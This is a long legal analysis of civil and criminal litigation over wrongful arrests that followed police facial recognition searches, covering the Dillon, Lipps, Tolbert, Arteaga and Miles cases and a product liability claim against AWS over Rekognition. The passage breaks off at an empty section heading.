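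A failure to train can count as a policy, but only when it amounts to deliberate indifference to people's rights. The standard example, from *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), is a city that arms its officers but never teaches them when they may shoot. Most failures are less obvious, so the claimant usually has to prove a pattern of earlier violations that should have alerted the city. *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) shows how demanding that requirement is. New Orleans prosecutors had withheld a blood test from a man who spent 14 years on death row, and a jury awarded him $14 million. The Supreme Court reversed the award because he had not proved a pattern of similar violations by that office.

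An officer's testimony that nobody had taught him what a match means would help Killinger but would not be enough. Killinger would also need evidence that Reno knew its officers would encounter such matches and did nothing. Reno can argue that the software belonged to a casino and that the city had no reason to train officers on another organisation's equipment. This seems a poor answer in a city full of casinos, where officers must regularly deal with people whom casino security has picked out. Killinger's lawyers can ask for the number of earlier calls of this kind. He would also have to show that the training he says was missing would have prevented his arrest. Half an hour on false matches might have prevented it, but so might ordinary instruction on checking a licence, which Reno presumably already gives.

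If the officer did not violate the Constitution, the city is not liable. If the officer did but has qualified immunity, the city can still be liable, and it may be the only defendant left to pay damages. This is why Woodruff lost so much by agreeing to drop Detroit from her case.

The casino is a private business that supplied information, so suing it over the arrest is about as hard as suing the shop was in Robert Williams's case. A business whose guards hold a customer until officers arrive is more exposed to liability, because holding someone is a separate act that needs its own justification under state law.

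### Dillon: what the officer is said to have left out

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. A face search on poor security footage listed Robert Dillon among the possible matches. Dillon, a commercial crabber aged about fifty, lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Police arrested him at home in front of his wife. He spent a night in jail, pledged the title to his truck to raise the bond and faced prosecution for months before the state dropped the charges. The ACLU says people still come up to him in public to ask about the case.

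The suit began on 10 June 2026. The amended version, which the ACLU filed on 13 July, names four defendants: the city of Jacksonville Beach; its investigator, Scott O'Connell; the sheriff of Jacksonville, whose office runs searches for neighbouring forces; and James Walters, a sergeant in that office who was responsible for the searches and for passing on the results. The original version, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), also named the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office operates FACES, a database of more than 38 million mugshots and driving licence photographs that at least 196 agencies could search in 2022. The amended version does not name him, and neither version names a software company.

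Everything that follows is the ACLU's account, which a court has yet to test. It alleges that when O'Connell applied for the warrant he knew, and left out, that:

- the footage used for the search was of low quality;
- the suspect was said to be a "regular" at that restaurant;
- a search of number plate cameras had not found Dillon's vehicles in the county in the days around the incident;
- Dillon had firmly denied the crime, and told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach;
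- he had distinctive physical features that the suspect lacked.

These omissions support a stronger claim than Woodruff's because, if the allegation is right, the officer already had the omitted facts. The absence of a plate-camera record proves little by itself, since the cameras record only the cars that pass them and a visitor can come in someone else's car. A denial also proves little, since most suspects deny the crime. But a judge would want to know why a regular customer lived five hours away, and the available explanation was a list of lookalikes. Under *Franks*, the court will weigh all the omitted facts together.

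Walters is in roughly the same position as the Michigan analyst whom Robert Williams did not sue. He can argue that he only sent a lead to another police force and that O'Connell made the decisions. To hold him liable, the ACLU must show that he helped cause an arrest without probable cause. Whether it can will probably depend on what he told O'Connell about the result.

The ACLU's case against the city relies on gaps in the city's policy. Jacksonville Beach's only written rule on face recognition, in force since April 2022, calls the results "strictly investigative leads" and requires officers to reach their own view of a suspect's identity. The city will naturally argue that O'Connell disobeyed this rule. The ACLU answers that the rule never explained how officers should reach that view. It did not cover how to judge the quality of a picture, what further evidence they needed before a warrant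 or a lineup, what they should disclose to a magistrate, or which supervisor had to approve the warrant application. The training materials for FACES also left the decision to the user. Good Morning America quotes the complaint's conclusion that the arrest was "the predictable consequence" of the city's failure to train and supervise.

The hard part for Dillon is showing that a wrongful arrest was predictable to this city. By 31 July 2024, when O'Connell applied for the warrant, news organisations had reported at least six wrongful arrests after face searches, including those of Williams, Oliver and Woodruff. They all happened elsewhere, and under *Connick* courts look for violations by the defendant's own staff. The ACLU's local example is Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville detectives arrested in 2015 over a fifty-dollar sale of crack cocaine after a FACES search with a low confidence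 level. Lynch has always said that the match was false, but a Florida appeals court upheld his conviction, so a court may hesitate to treat his arrest as a warning. The ACLU also cites Jalil Richardson, whom the Jacksonville sheriff's office brought from North Carolina over a car theft and held for nearly three months before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. His is the fifteenth known case on the ACLU's count, but it came too late to have put anyone on notice in 2024. Dillon may do better to argue, under *Canton*, that giving officers such a tool with no instructions was an obvious danger, whether or not anything had yet gone wrong.

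The complaint also alleges that the city hired O'Connell despite a record of misconduct at another force. This kind of claim is very hard to win because the Supreme Court requires the particular injury to have been a plainly obvious consequence of hiring the particular person. The record the complaint describes concerns O'Connell's temper, not his detective work.

Dillon wants damages and, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, a court order changing police policy. To get such an order from a federal court, a plaintiff must show that the harm is likely to happen to him again, which many people who were unlawfully arrested once cannot do. Dillon can at least argue that his photographs are still in the databases and that his face has not changed.

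### Lipps and Reid: arrested far from the crime

US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected her of bank frauds committed more than a thousand miles from her home in Tennessee. Prosecutors dropped the case after her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. She is suing Fargo and one of its detectives for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

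She filed the suit in September 2026, and no court has ruled on it yet. The suit reasonably omits the marshals, since Section 1983 does not cover federal officers. Officers who carry out another state's warrant may also generally rely on it if it looks valid, so responsibility falls on whoever obtained it.

Lipps's bank records prove that she was innocent, but they are weaker evidence that the detective did anything wrong. Leaving them out of the application was not deceit unless the detective had them or knew what they would show, and courts in several circuits have held that officers who already have probable cause need not look for evidence of innocence. Lipps therefore has to attack the application itself, as Osorio did, by showing that the rest of it would have counted for very little with a judge who knew where her name came from.

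Her claim for the months in jail faces a separate difficulty. In *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), Texas police held a man for several days on a warrant meant for his brother, who had been using his name. The Supreme Court found no constitutional violation because the warrant was valid and jailers need not investigate every claim of innocence, though it accepted that a long enough detention might be different. If the detective misled the judge, however, the warrant does not defeat her claim, and she can seek damages for the whole period. The amount is hard to predict. Williams settled for $300,000 after 30 hours in custody, and at that rate six months would come to more than $40 million, which no city would agree to pay.

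Fortune (2023) reported that Georgia police arrested Randal Quran Reid in November 2022 on a Louisiana warrant and held him for several days, although he said he had never been to Louisiana. He sued over the use of facial recognition by a Louisiana sheriff's detective, and the case settled.

In these cases, the misidentified person often lives far from the crime because police now search larger photo galleries. When a detective searches one county's photographs, the lookalikes live nearby, but a statewide or national search returns people with no connection to the area. An address hundreds of miles away should make an officer doubt the match.

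### The case for the officers, and the replies

Officers usually defend these arrests by saying that a trained person reviewed the match, a witness confirmed it and a judge signed the warrant. They rarely cite the software's match alone. This is a serious defence, because each of those people could have stopped the arrest and the law does not expect officers to be right every time. The fifteen known failures also do not show how often the same procedure led police to the right person, and nobody has published that figure.

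Human review is the easiest of the three to rebut. The ACLU cites an average error rate of around 30% for professional facial examiners in simulated searches, and most detectives are not professional examiners. Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland both went to jail after an officer looked at the pictures and agreed with the software. The reviewer may also know the software's score, and a high number that looks like a percentage discourages independent judgment, a tendency known as automation bias.

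A witness is much better evidence, and courts ordinarily treat an eyewitness's identification as enough for probable cause unless the officer has reason to doubt it. But a face search selects a suspect because he looks like the culprit, so a witness with an honest and fairly good memory will tend to pick him even if he is innocent. In an ordinary lineup, police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his face, such as a fingerprint, so an innocent suspect has no particular reason to look like the culprit.

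If a suspect has an 8% chance of being the culprit before a lineup, and a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time, the chance that a suspect the witness picks is the culprit depends on how often the same witness would pick an innocent suspect.

| Innocent suspect in the lineup | Chance that the witness picks them | Chance that a picked suspect is the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| No special likeness to the culprit | 5% | 51% |
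| A lookalike from a face search | 30% | 15% |
| A very close lookalike | 50% | 9% |

The percentages in the middle column are assumptions, but whatever their exact values, the more the lookalike resembles the culprit, the less a witness's pick adds to the match. The ACLU counts lineups of this kind in more than half of the fifteen cases. It says the witness in Dillon's case had not seen the crime. Detroit, under its settlement with Williams, and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a match followed by a lineup.

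This does not make the lineup worthless or the officer liable. A detective who did not understand the problem was at most careless, though that excuse should weaken as more police come to understand it. An officer who knows that a match preceded the lineup and does not tell the magistrate omits a fact that affects how much weight the identification deserves.

Officers' best protection is a judge's signature on the warrant. In *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), the Supreme Court called a judge's approval the clearest indication that officers acted reasonably. Claimants can overcome this protection in two narrow ways. They can prove that the officer misled the judge or, under *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), that the application was so weak that no reasonably competent officer would have made it. Osorio's case shows why the first argument is more promising where police have used face recognition,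 since officers have often described the match as an identification and left out other details. Detroit's settlement now requires officers to send the magistrate the lead report, and ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in warrant applications.

Better disclosure would prevent some arrests, because some judges would refuse to sign the warrant, but it would make the remaining arrests harder to sue over. An officer who tells the judge everything has a nearly complete defence if the judge signs, and the judge has absolute immunity, so the innocent person would need a claim against the city or the company that sold the software.

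## State v. Arteaga and State v. Tolbert: what courts learned about the software

A claim against the company that sold the software requires evidence about the software, and so far criminal defendants have made most of the requests for it. Two of those defendants are Francisco Arteaga in New Jersey and Qeyeon Tolbert in Ohio. Neither is a proven case of misidentification, since Arteaga eventually pleaded guilty and police found a gun in Tolbert's apartment. Their cases show what records a face search creates, who holds them and how few reach a judge.

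### The thirteen requests in Arteaga

On 29 November 2019 a man robbed a money-transfer and phone-repair shop in West New York, New Jersey, hit an employee with a pistol and left with $8,950. New Jersey's intelligence centre ran facial recognition on a still from the security footage, found no match and offered to search again if it got a better image. Detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York police, where a detective took his own still, searched with it and named Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee and the shop's manager then picked Arteaga from lineups. The manager had not been there during the robbery but thought she recognised the man on the video from an earlier visit.

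Arteaga's lawyers asked the prosecutors for thirteen items, which the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) sets out in full:

1. the software's name and maker, and each algorithm's version and year;
2. the source code, meaning the program as its authors wrote it;
3. the facial features the system measures and the weight it gives each one;
4. its error rates, how the testers calculated them, and whether they came from a laboratory or real use;
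5. its results in NIST's tests;
6. the original probe image;
7. every edited copy of the probe image, with a list of the edits;
8. the database photograph that matched, with its score and rank;
9. an explanation of the scoring scale;
10. the candidate list, or its first twenty entries, with scores;
11. the database's size, sources, upkeep, access rules and privacy policy;
12. the analyst's report and notes, including any on other candidates;
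13. the analyst's name, training and qualifications.

Prosecutors handed over items 8 and 10 as lists of the top ten candidates with their scores, plus some handwritten notes. Many of the stills came with two candidate lists, so the New York police had apparently used either two databases or two programs, but the defence could not tell which.

The trial judge refused the other eleven items because the New York police held them and the prosecutor did not control that department. She also thought the software had produced only a photograph of someone who resembled the robber, and that the witnesses had supplied the probable cause. Her position was defensible. Courts usually let the defence inspect a forensic tool because an expert will rely on it in front of the jury, and these prosecutors did not intend to mention the software at trial.

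On 7 June 2023 the appeal court reversed that decision and ordered the state to produce all eleven. A lineup built around a mistaken match doesn't include the real culprit, so the software's reliability affects how much weight the witness's identification deserves. The candidate list might also lead to another suspect, and a flawed search would help the defence argue that the investigation was poor. The prosecutors objected that the material was only "potentially exculpatory". The court replied that nobody could know whether it was exculpatory without examining it.

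On the question of control, the court held that the New York police had joined the prosecution's team by running the search at its request. The prosecutors had never claimed they couldn't get the records, only that Arteaga should subpoena them himself. The court put the burden of getting them on the state because the technology was new and untested. If trade secrets were at stake, the trial judge could limit who saw the material or examine it in private.

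Arteaga lost on one point when the court let the witnesses' identifications stand. It reasoned that the reason police put someone in a lineup has no bearing on whether the lineup was fair. That is sound under the rules on lineups, but it doesn't address the problem of lookalikes in lineups.

The state did not appeal, but the ruling did little to help Arteaga. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that he had always denied the robbery and said he had never been to New Jersey. He still took a plea deal, so the software was never tested at trial. A defendant who has spent years in jail awaiting trial may have good reasons to accept a deal, whatever the records would show.

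### New Jersey's Supreme Court shortens the list

Other defendants copied Arteaga's list. Tybear Miles, charged with a 2021 murder in Jersey City, asked for the same thirteen items word for word, and the trial judge granted them all. When prosecutors tried to appeal, the New Jersey Appellate Division (2025) rejected the attempt on the ground that Arteaga's case had settled the matter.

In Miles's case, an informant who had not seen the shooting recognised a man in street-camera footage, knew him by a nickname and supplied his Instagram username. An officer ran the profile photograph through a face search, which pointed to Miles. Prosecutors later produced two candidate lists. Miles ranked eighth of ten on one, and his photographs filled the first five places on the other. The New Jersey State Police could find no record of any request in the case, so the source of the lists remained unclear.

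On 24 June 2026, in *State v. Tybear Miles*, the state's Supreme Court unanimously rejected an automatic checklist (Fasciale, 2026). Prosecutors must disclose the tool's name, maker, version, age and published error rates, as well as the database and the operator. They must also disclose how police used the tool, including the original and edited probe images, the photographs that matched and the scoring scale. The court expected this basic information to be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases.

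A defendant must show more to get source code and other proprietary information. The court applied a test from *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey case about software that interprets DNA samples. The side that wants secrecy must first show good cause for it. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for the information. The judge weighs whether an expert supports the request, how specific the request is, how well a court order could protect the company's secrets, and anything else particular to the case. Arteaga had filed a detailed statement from an expert. Miles had none, and his lawyer admitted in court that he did not know how helpful the source code would be. Miles can ask again once he has the basic records.

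The order makes sense, because an expert can hardly explain what he needs from a program without knowing which one it is. It also means that only a defendant who can pay for an expert, or whose public defender can, is likely to see a system's inner workings. The court left the remedy to the trial judge if a supplier refuses to cooperate with the prosecutors.

### Tolbert: a warrant that did not mention the search

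Blake Story was shot twice in the back on a Cleveland street on the evening of 14 February 2024, and paramedics found his body at home the next day. Street cameras had recorded the killing but had not captured a usable image of the gunman's face. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man go from the area of 403 East 152nd Street to a shop. He resembled the gunman in build, hair, clothing and walk. The detectives sent stills from the shop's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, an office that shares intelligence among police forces.

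The center ran the stills through Clearview AI, whose software searches more than 70 billion photographs collected from the internet. At the false-match rate of 1 in 10 million used earlier, a search that size would return about 7,000 photographs of the wrong people. This search returned eight photographs, two of them of Tolbert, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). Either Clearview's match threshold is far stricter than that rate implies, or something else shortened the list. Items 4, 9 and 10 on Arteaga's list are the kind of records that would show which.

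In its email, the center called Tolbert a "likely match". Detective Michael Legg wrote in his warrant application that police had "received an identification" through the center, and that the man was on parole at Apartment 1 of the building. He did not mention Clearview, face recognition or the other people in the results. The judge signed the warrant the same day. Officers searched the apartment and found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas jumpsuit (the gunman had worn dark Adidas clothes). A grand jury charged Tolbert with murder.

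Tolbert's lawyer learned of the face recognition search from the prosecution's files. Fallon (2024), in *Defendant Tolbert's Motion to Suppress Search Warrant and All Evidence Collected*, asked for a *Franks* hearing on whether Legg had misled the judge and a second hearing on whether face recognition was reliable enough to use as evidence. For the second hearing, he wanted Clearview's manuals and its agreements with the police. Prosecutors then said they would not use face recognition at trial, so the court dropped that hearing.

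The argument that face recognition only supplied a lead failed in New Jersey, but in Ohio it kept the software out of court altogether. It will often be available, because police say they use face recognition only for leads. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (Kessler, Gilbert and Levenson, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* review of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states, which found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the search.

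The first suppression order came on 9 January 2025. The trial judge compared the center's report to an anonymous informant's tip passed on by someone who admitted it was unreliable. Prosecutors appealed, which in Ohio required them to certify that the ruling had destroyed any reasonable prospect of convicting Tolbert. On 25 September 2025 the Eighth District Court of Appeals reversed, though not because it approved of the warrant. Calabrese (2025) explained in *State v. Tolbert* that the trial judge had never found that Legg's statements were knowingly or recklessly false, or decided whether the rest of the application was enough without them.

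She also sent back a question under *State v. Castagnola* (2015), in which Ohio's Supreme Court held that an officer may not present an important and debatable inference as fact, because testing inferences is the judge's job. On 6 January 2026 the trial judge made the missing findings, called the statements deliberately false or reckless, and threw out the evidence again. Prosecutors appealed three days later and filed their brief on 17 March, and the ACLU and its allies filed theirs on 27 April. No ruling in this second appeal appears to be public.

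The prosecution's best argument is that police did not need Tolbert's name because a search warrant is for a place. Legg had written that the man on camera went in and out of the front door of 403 East 152nd Street on the day of the application, and prosecutors say that door opens only into Apartment 1. They also point out that detectives compared the stills with other photographs of Tolbert, and they deny that Legg's account was false or omitted anything required.

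Legg never told the judge about the door. His application described a three-storey building with several apartments, and Kessler and colleagues argue that only the "identification" tied the suspect to Apartment 1. The police report that explains the door's layout is dated 21 February, a day after the judge signed the warrant. A court reviewing a warrant normally asks what the judge was told, so the omission may decide the appeal.

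Legg's state of mind is also open to argument. According to his application, police had sealed the premises in November 2022, fifteen months before the murder, which looks like text left over from another case. The application also describes the gunman running both north and south from the same spot. These mistakes suggest carelessness, which matters under *Castagnola*. If Legg was merely negligent, the court adds the missing facts and asks whether the judge could still have signed the warrant. If he acted deliberately or with conscious indifference, the court suppresses the evidence without asking that question. Legg acknowledged at the hearing that he had received the warning printed on Clearview's results, which counts against him.

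One American judge has examined a face-search product after a full hearing. In September 2024 Judge Andrew Gordon excluded the results of a program called FaceVACS in the Minnesota burglary case *State v. Archambault*. An analyst received 20 booking photographs from the program, picked out Gerald Archambault and did not keep the search results. Gordon found that the program and the analyst's process "do not reliably and consistently produce accurate results", but he let the prosecution continue because a separate tip had named Archambault. A claimant suing the maker would cite that finding. The maker would answer that the finding covers the analyst's conduct as well as the program, and that it sold the algorithm Gordon described, one designed to produce "possibilities".

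### What the disclaimer does for each side

Every page of the Clearview report in Tolbert's case described the results as leads and as "not intended or permitted to be used as admissible evidence". On its website, which Fallon attached to his motion, Clearview also makes no guarantees of accuracy, warns that results may mix the right person with similar-looking people, and makes the customer responsible for checking them.

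The warning is evidence against the police of what they knew, much as Florence's policy may be in Osorio's case. In a Section 1983 suit, it helps show that an omission was reckless rather than innocent.

Clearview could use the same words to defend itself. The warning on each page would weaken a claim that the company failed to warn, and Clearview could argue that a detective caused the harm by ignoring the instructions. The suppliers in Robert Williams's case could have relied on a similar warning. Some companies also forbid particular uses in their contracts, which strengthens the argument.

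A claimant can answer that, under American product law, a warning generally does not excuse a maker from liability for a danger that a reasonable design change would have removed. If Clearview could have rejected poor images, or required officers to record what else they had checked before it released a name, a printed warning may not be enough.

The other answer is in the disclaimer's wording, which also tells officers that the report is for internal use, that they should not share it outside their agency, and that the results should not be included in any court filing. An officer who followed this literally would leave the search out of his warrant application, the same omission that misled the judge in Cleveland. The prosecutors and the trial judge disagreed about whether a warrant application counts as a court filing. Clearview could reply that the sensible reading is to gather independent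 evidence and base the application on that, which is probably what the author meant. But Fallon attributes the text to Clearview, while Calabrese's opinion calls it the fusion center's disclaimer. A claimant would have to find out who wrote it, because if the center did, Clearview can't take credit for the warning or be held responsible for its defects.

### What a civil claimant would need, and how secrecy gets in the way

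Suppose an innocent person sues a developer and says its matching software was defective. Arteaga's list covers much of what that claimant would have to prove:

| What the claimant must show | Items on the list | Who probably holds the evidence | Risk of a trade-secret objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which product and version made the match | 1 | Police | Low |
| How close the match was, and who else the search returned | 8, 9, 10 | Police | Low, except for how the scores are calculated |
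| How often that version returns the wrong person | 4, 5, 11 | NIST, the developer and the database's owner | High for the developer's own tests |
| What in the design caused the errors | 2, 3 | Developer | Very high |
| That police handling does not explain the error | 6, 7, 12, 13 | Police | Low |

The records in the two rows with the greatest secrecy problem can distinguish a defective product from a sound one that returned a wrong match by chance. The other records establish that the match was wrong and perhaps that the officers were careless, but a developer can concede both and still deny a defect.

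A modern face recognition program learns how to compare faces from its training photographs, so reading its source code might expose a bug in the surrounding program without explaining why two strangers scored alike. A claimant would often do better to have an expert test the same version at the same settings, using photographs as poor as the one police used. The test could show how often the product fails and whether a stricter threshold would have prevented the arrest. Arteaga did not request such a test or the training photographs, although his expert called training data critical. He also did not request complaints from other customers or information about any safer design the developer had rejected, which matter far more in a product claim than in a robbery trial.

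US law gives trade secrets no absolute protection from disclosure in civil cases. A company that objects usually has to show that the information is secret and that releasing it would do harm. The claimant then has to show that the information is relevant and necessary. Judges often compromise by letting only the lawyers and their experts see the material, so later claimants cannot use what an earlier one found and must pay for their own experts. Even customers can be refused information. South Wales Police, a British force, could not get details of its supplier's training data.

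A bigger obstacle is that the complaint must contain facts that make a defect plausible before the claimant can get the company's records. Without those facts, a court can dismiss the lawsuit early. Public NIST test results can help supply them, but only if the claimant knows which developer's algorithm police used and NIST has tested something close to it. A claimant who sues only the police can get their records, as Michael Oliver's lawyers did in Detroit, and can then subpoena the developer, which is not a party to the case. Federal judges may cancel a subpoena that demands trade secrets unless the claimant shows a substantial need for them.

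Criminal disclosure rarely supplies the missing information about the software. In *State v. Robertson* (2014), New Jersey's appeal court held that prosecutors need not hand over records held by the private contractor that maintained a breath-testing machine. The defendant had to subpoena the company, and the same could apply to files that a software supplier has never given to police. The right to disclosure also ends with the prosecution, so people with the clearest proof that the software was wrong are often the first to lose that right. Robert Williams's charge, for example, ended two weeks after his arrest.

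## Gatlin and Amazon Web Services: a product claim against the software's maker

Christopher Gatlin is on the ACLU's list of wrongful arrests. According to ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026), he amended his existing lawsuit to add Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, as a defendant. He claims product liability, alleging that Rekognition, AWS's online image recognition service, misidentified him. AWS says its terms forbid police to use the service in criminal investigations. No court appears to have ruled on the claim, so Rekognition's part in the arrest remains an allegation.

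Unlike the searches that DataWorks and Clearview sell to police, Rekognition is a general service, open to any customer who pays a small fee for each picture. The complaint in another suit, *B.H. v. Amazon.com, Inc*, describes businesses and government bodies as customers for Rekognition's face recognition. If a seller this removed from police work can be liable for an arrest, many other suppliers of general software could be too.

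### The arrest and the sixteen months

In December 2020 two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform in Pagedale, outside St. Louis, and left him with a brain injury. Matthew Shute, a county transit detective, had a blurred still from a small camera on a parked bus. It showed a man with his hood up and a surgical mask over part of his face. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that Shute, after months without a lead, ran the still through a regional system holding more than 250,000 mugshots. The system returned several people, and Shute chose Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four. Gatlin's photograph was in the system because of traffic violations and a 2018 burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped.

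On 9 August 2021 officers showed six photographs to Feldman, who told them he remembered very little. Body-camera footage shows him putting Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointing to another man, then wavering between the two. A St. Louis city detective, Matthew Welle, asked him to picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman chose Gatlin, and Welle had him sign the photograph. Police had no other evidence. They arrested Gatlin a few days later, and he could not pay the $75,000 cash bond.

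The footage came to light only when an officer mentioned it while testifying before trial. In February 2024 Judge Brian May watched it and immediately threw out the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March, and in January 2025 Gatlin sued the agencies and officers.

Accounts of Gatlin's time in jail range from 16 months to two years. The best-supported figure is 16 months, from the Post, which interviewed him and reviewed court records. It reports that he was held that long partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release and had to go back. The Kansas City Defender's *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged* and CaraComp's *Facial St. Louis Lawsuit* (2026) give 17 months, which may only reflect rounding. ID Tech, which gives about two years, probably confused his time in jail with the roughly two years and seven months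 he took to clear his name. Any defendant will argue that Gatlin was responsible for the months he spent in jail after cutting off the monitor. He can answer that he would never have worn one without the false charge.

### From Amazon's servers to the detective

The Post's investigation mentions neither Amazon nor Rekognition, so Gatlin first has to prove that Rekognition did the matching. If it did, AWS was the developer. The regional programme that ran the mugshot system was the integrator and owned the database. The police forces were deployers, and Shute was the user.

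Amazon's documentation for programmers describes how the system would have worked. The customer loads its photographs into a "collection", Amazon's term for a gallery. To search, the customer sends a probe image and may set a maximum number of results and a threshold, which is 80% by default. The service returns the results to the customer's own software, which controls what the detective sees.

The regional programme therefore probably controlled the gallery, the threshold and what Shute saw on screen. It also wrote the instructions, including a user manual which warns that the system can suggest accurate candidates only from a high-quality image. AWS controlled the matching model, the default settings and the decision to keep serving the account.

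Gatlin's lawyers most need to know what threshold the programme used. A score just above a very low threshold would suggest the customer was responsible. A score above 99% would mean the service failed at the setting Amazon recommends for police, and AWS could hardly blame anyone else. Online services usually log the requests they receive, so the lawyers may still be able to find the threshold if AWS or the programme kept the logs from 2021.

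### The 2018 test and the 2020 pause

Amazon had argued publicly about this threshold three years before Gatlin's arrest. In July 2018 the ACLU of Northern California loaded 25,000 arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched them for all 535 members of Congress, with the threshold left at 80%. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members to people in the photographs. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but 39% of the false matches.

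Amazon replied that 80% was suitable for pictures of everyday objects and that it advised police to use at least 95%. Within days it was recommending 99% for public safety work. It also said it had searched more than 850,000 faces for the same politicians at 99% and found no false matches.

The two tests allow a rough estimate for a gallery the size of the one in St. Louis. When a test finds no errors, three divided by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit for the true error rate.

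| Threshold | Comparisons in the test | False matches | False matches per comparison | Innocent people expected in a search of 250,000 mugshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (ACLU) | 13.4 million | 28 | 1 in 478,000 | 0.5 |
| 99% (Amazon) | 455 million | 0 | Below about 1 in 150 million | Below 0.002 |

At an 80% threshold, a search for someone who is not in the gallery would return at least one innocent person about four times in ten, and at 99% it would almost never do so. The comparison is loose, because the tests used different photographs, Amazon did not publish its collection, both sides searched with clear portraits, and Amazon has since updated the model. Still, Shute's search returned several people, more than the 80% setting would usually produce. That suggests the search used a lower threshold or returned a list of fixed length, though a bad image might have had the same effect.

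Police were already known to use Rekognition this way. In early 2019 Gizmodo reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's first police customers, set no threshold and received five candidates for every search.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition's face comparison, with exceptions for organisations looking for missing or trafficked people. In May 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely. Shute ran his search between December 2020 and August 2021, while the pause was in force. If Rekognition did the matching, AWS can argue that it had already prohibited the search, and Gatlin can respond that the service ran it anyway.

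### Is a cloud service a product?

A Missouri statute sets out what Gatlin must prove. The seller must have transferred a product in the course of its business, and someone must have used it in a "reasonably anticipated" way. The product must have been defective and unreasonably dangerous, or unreasonably dangerous without an adequate warning. Gatlin must have suffered damage as a direct result. He can bring this kind of claim even though he never bought or used Rekognition, because Missouri's Supreme Court extended the liability to bystanders in *Giberson v. Ford Motor Co.* (1974).

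AWS can argue that it transferred nothing, because the customer sends a picture and gets back some numbers while the model stays in Amazon's data centres. The most useful precedent for AWS is probably *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), about a risk score that New Jersey judges used to decide whom to release before trial. A mother whose son was murdered by a released man sued the foundation that created the score. The federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law, because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and because information and guidance are not products. A face match is also information that helps an official decide what to do with someone.

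Gatlin can distinguish that case because AWS sells Rekognition for money, in identical form, to large numbers of customers. He can also cite cases from the 1980s in which federal appeals courts treated mass-produced flight charts as products after pilots relied on wrong ones and crashed, even though a chart is only information on paper. A later court refused to treat a book about mushrooms as a product and explained that a chart is more like a compass. Rekognition's output is closer to a compass reading than to a book, because people don't consult it for ideas. More recently, the federal judge handling the lawsuits over teenagers' use of social media asked whether each disputed feature resembled a physical product, instead of classifying a whole app. Under that approach, Rekognition's threshold setting looks like a promising basis for Gatlin's claim because it works much like a guard on a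 machine.

Missouri's appeal courts do not seem to have ruled on software of this kind. The flight chart cases are the better comparison, but a cautious trial judge could reasonably leave it to the legislature to extend product liability to such software. AWS can also argue that product liability law is meant for physical injury and damaged property. As for harm, the statute requires only that the plaintiff "was damaged", so Gatlin can argue that sixteen months in a cell qualifies.

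He may also have to answer an objection that he sued AWS too late. Missouri generally allowed five years for injury claims of this kind, and the fifth anniversary of his arrest fell in mid-August 2026, about a week before ID Tech's report of 21 August. If he added AWS after the deadline, he will have to argue that the five years began only when he could first have known that software was to blame.

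### Designing for a detective

Missouri law is more favorable to design claims than the law in many states. Its courts let juries decide whether a product was "unreasonably dangerous" without defining the phrase for them. A claimant doesn't have to prove that a safer design existed, though in practice jurors will want to hear about one.

Gatlin can point to three changes AWS could have made. It could have fixed the threshold at 99% for any account belonging to a police body. It could have refused to return more than one or two candidates on such accounts. It could also have rejected poor images. Amazon's own documentation helps him on this last point, because it describes a filter that can exclude poor-quality face images from a search, though it is off by default for searches. He would need to show that the filter was available when the programme built its system, and an expert would have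 to show that it would have rejected a hooded, masked face.

Gatlin will want the judge to read the Missouri case *Nesselrode v. Executive Beechcraft* (1986). A plane crashed after mechanics swapped two nearly identical parts. The Missouri Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer, whose design had made the mechanics' mistake easy by allowing the parts to be interchanged.

AWS's answer is that Rekognition has many uses, unlike an aeroplane part. A low threshold is sensible for someone sorting family photographs, where a false match does no harm and a missed one is annoying. Customers can raise the threshold by changing one setting, and Amazon had publicly told police customers to do so. AWS might also rely on the component-part rule, since the regional programme built the finished system. A search of that still at a 99% threshold would probably have returned nobody, but in other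 cases the same threshold would miss guilty people.

The argument that a higher default threshold would miss more suspects is weaker than it looks. Missing a suspect leaves the police where they were before the search, and AWS's own advice shows that it thought police should accept more missed suspects in exchange for fewer false matches. The argument that the default is meant for general use is better, but once AWS knows that an account belongs to the police, a single default for all customers becomes hard to defend.

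Gatlin will also need evidence of how the software performs on photographs like the one Shute used. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that nobody has independently tested the technology's accuracy in the way police normally use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. Gatlin would have to pay for that test himself.

### What warnings did police have?

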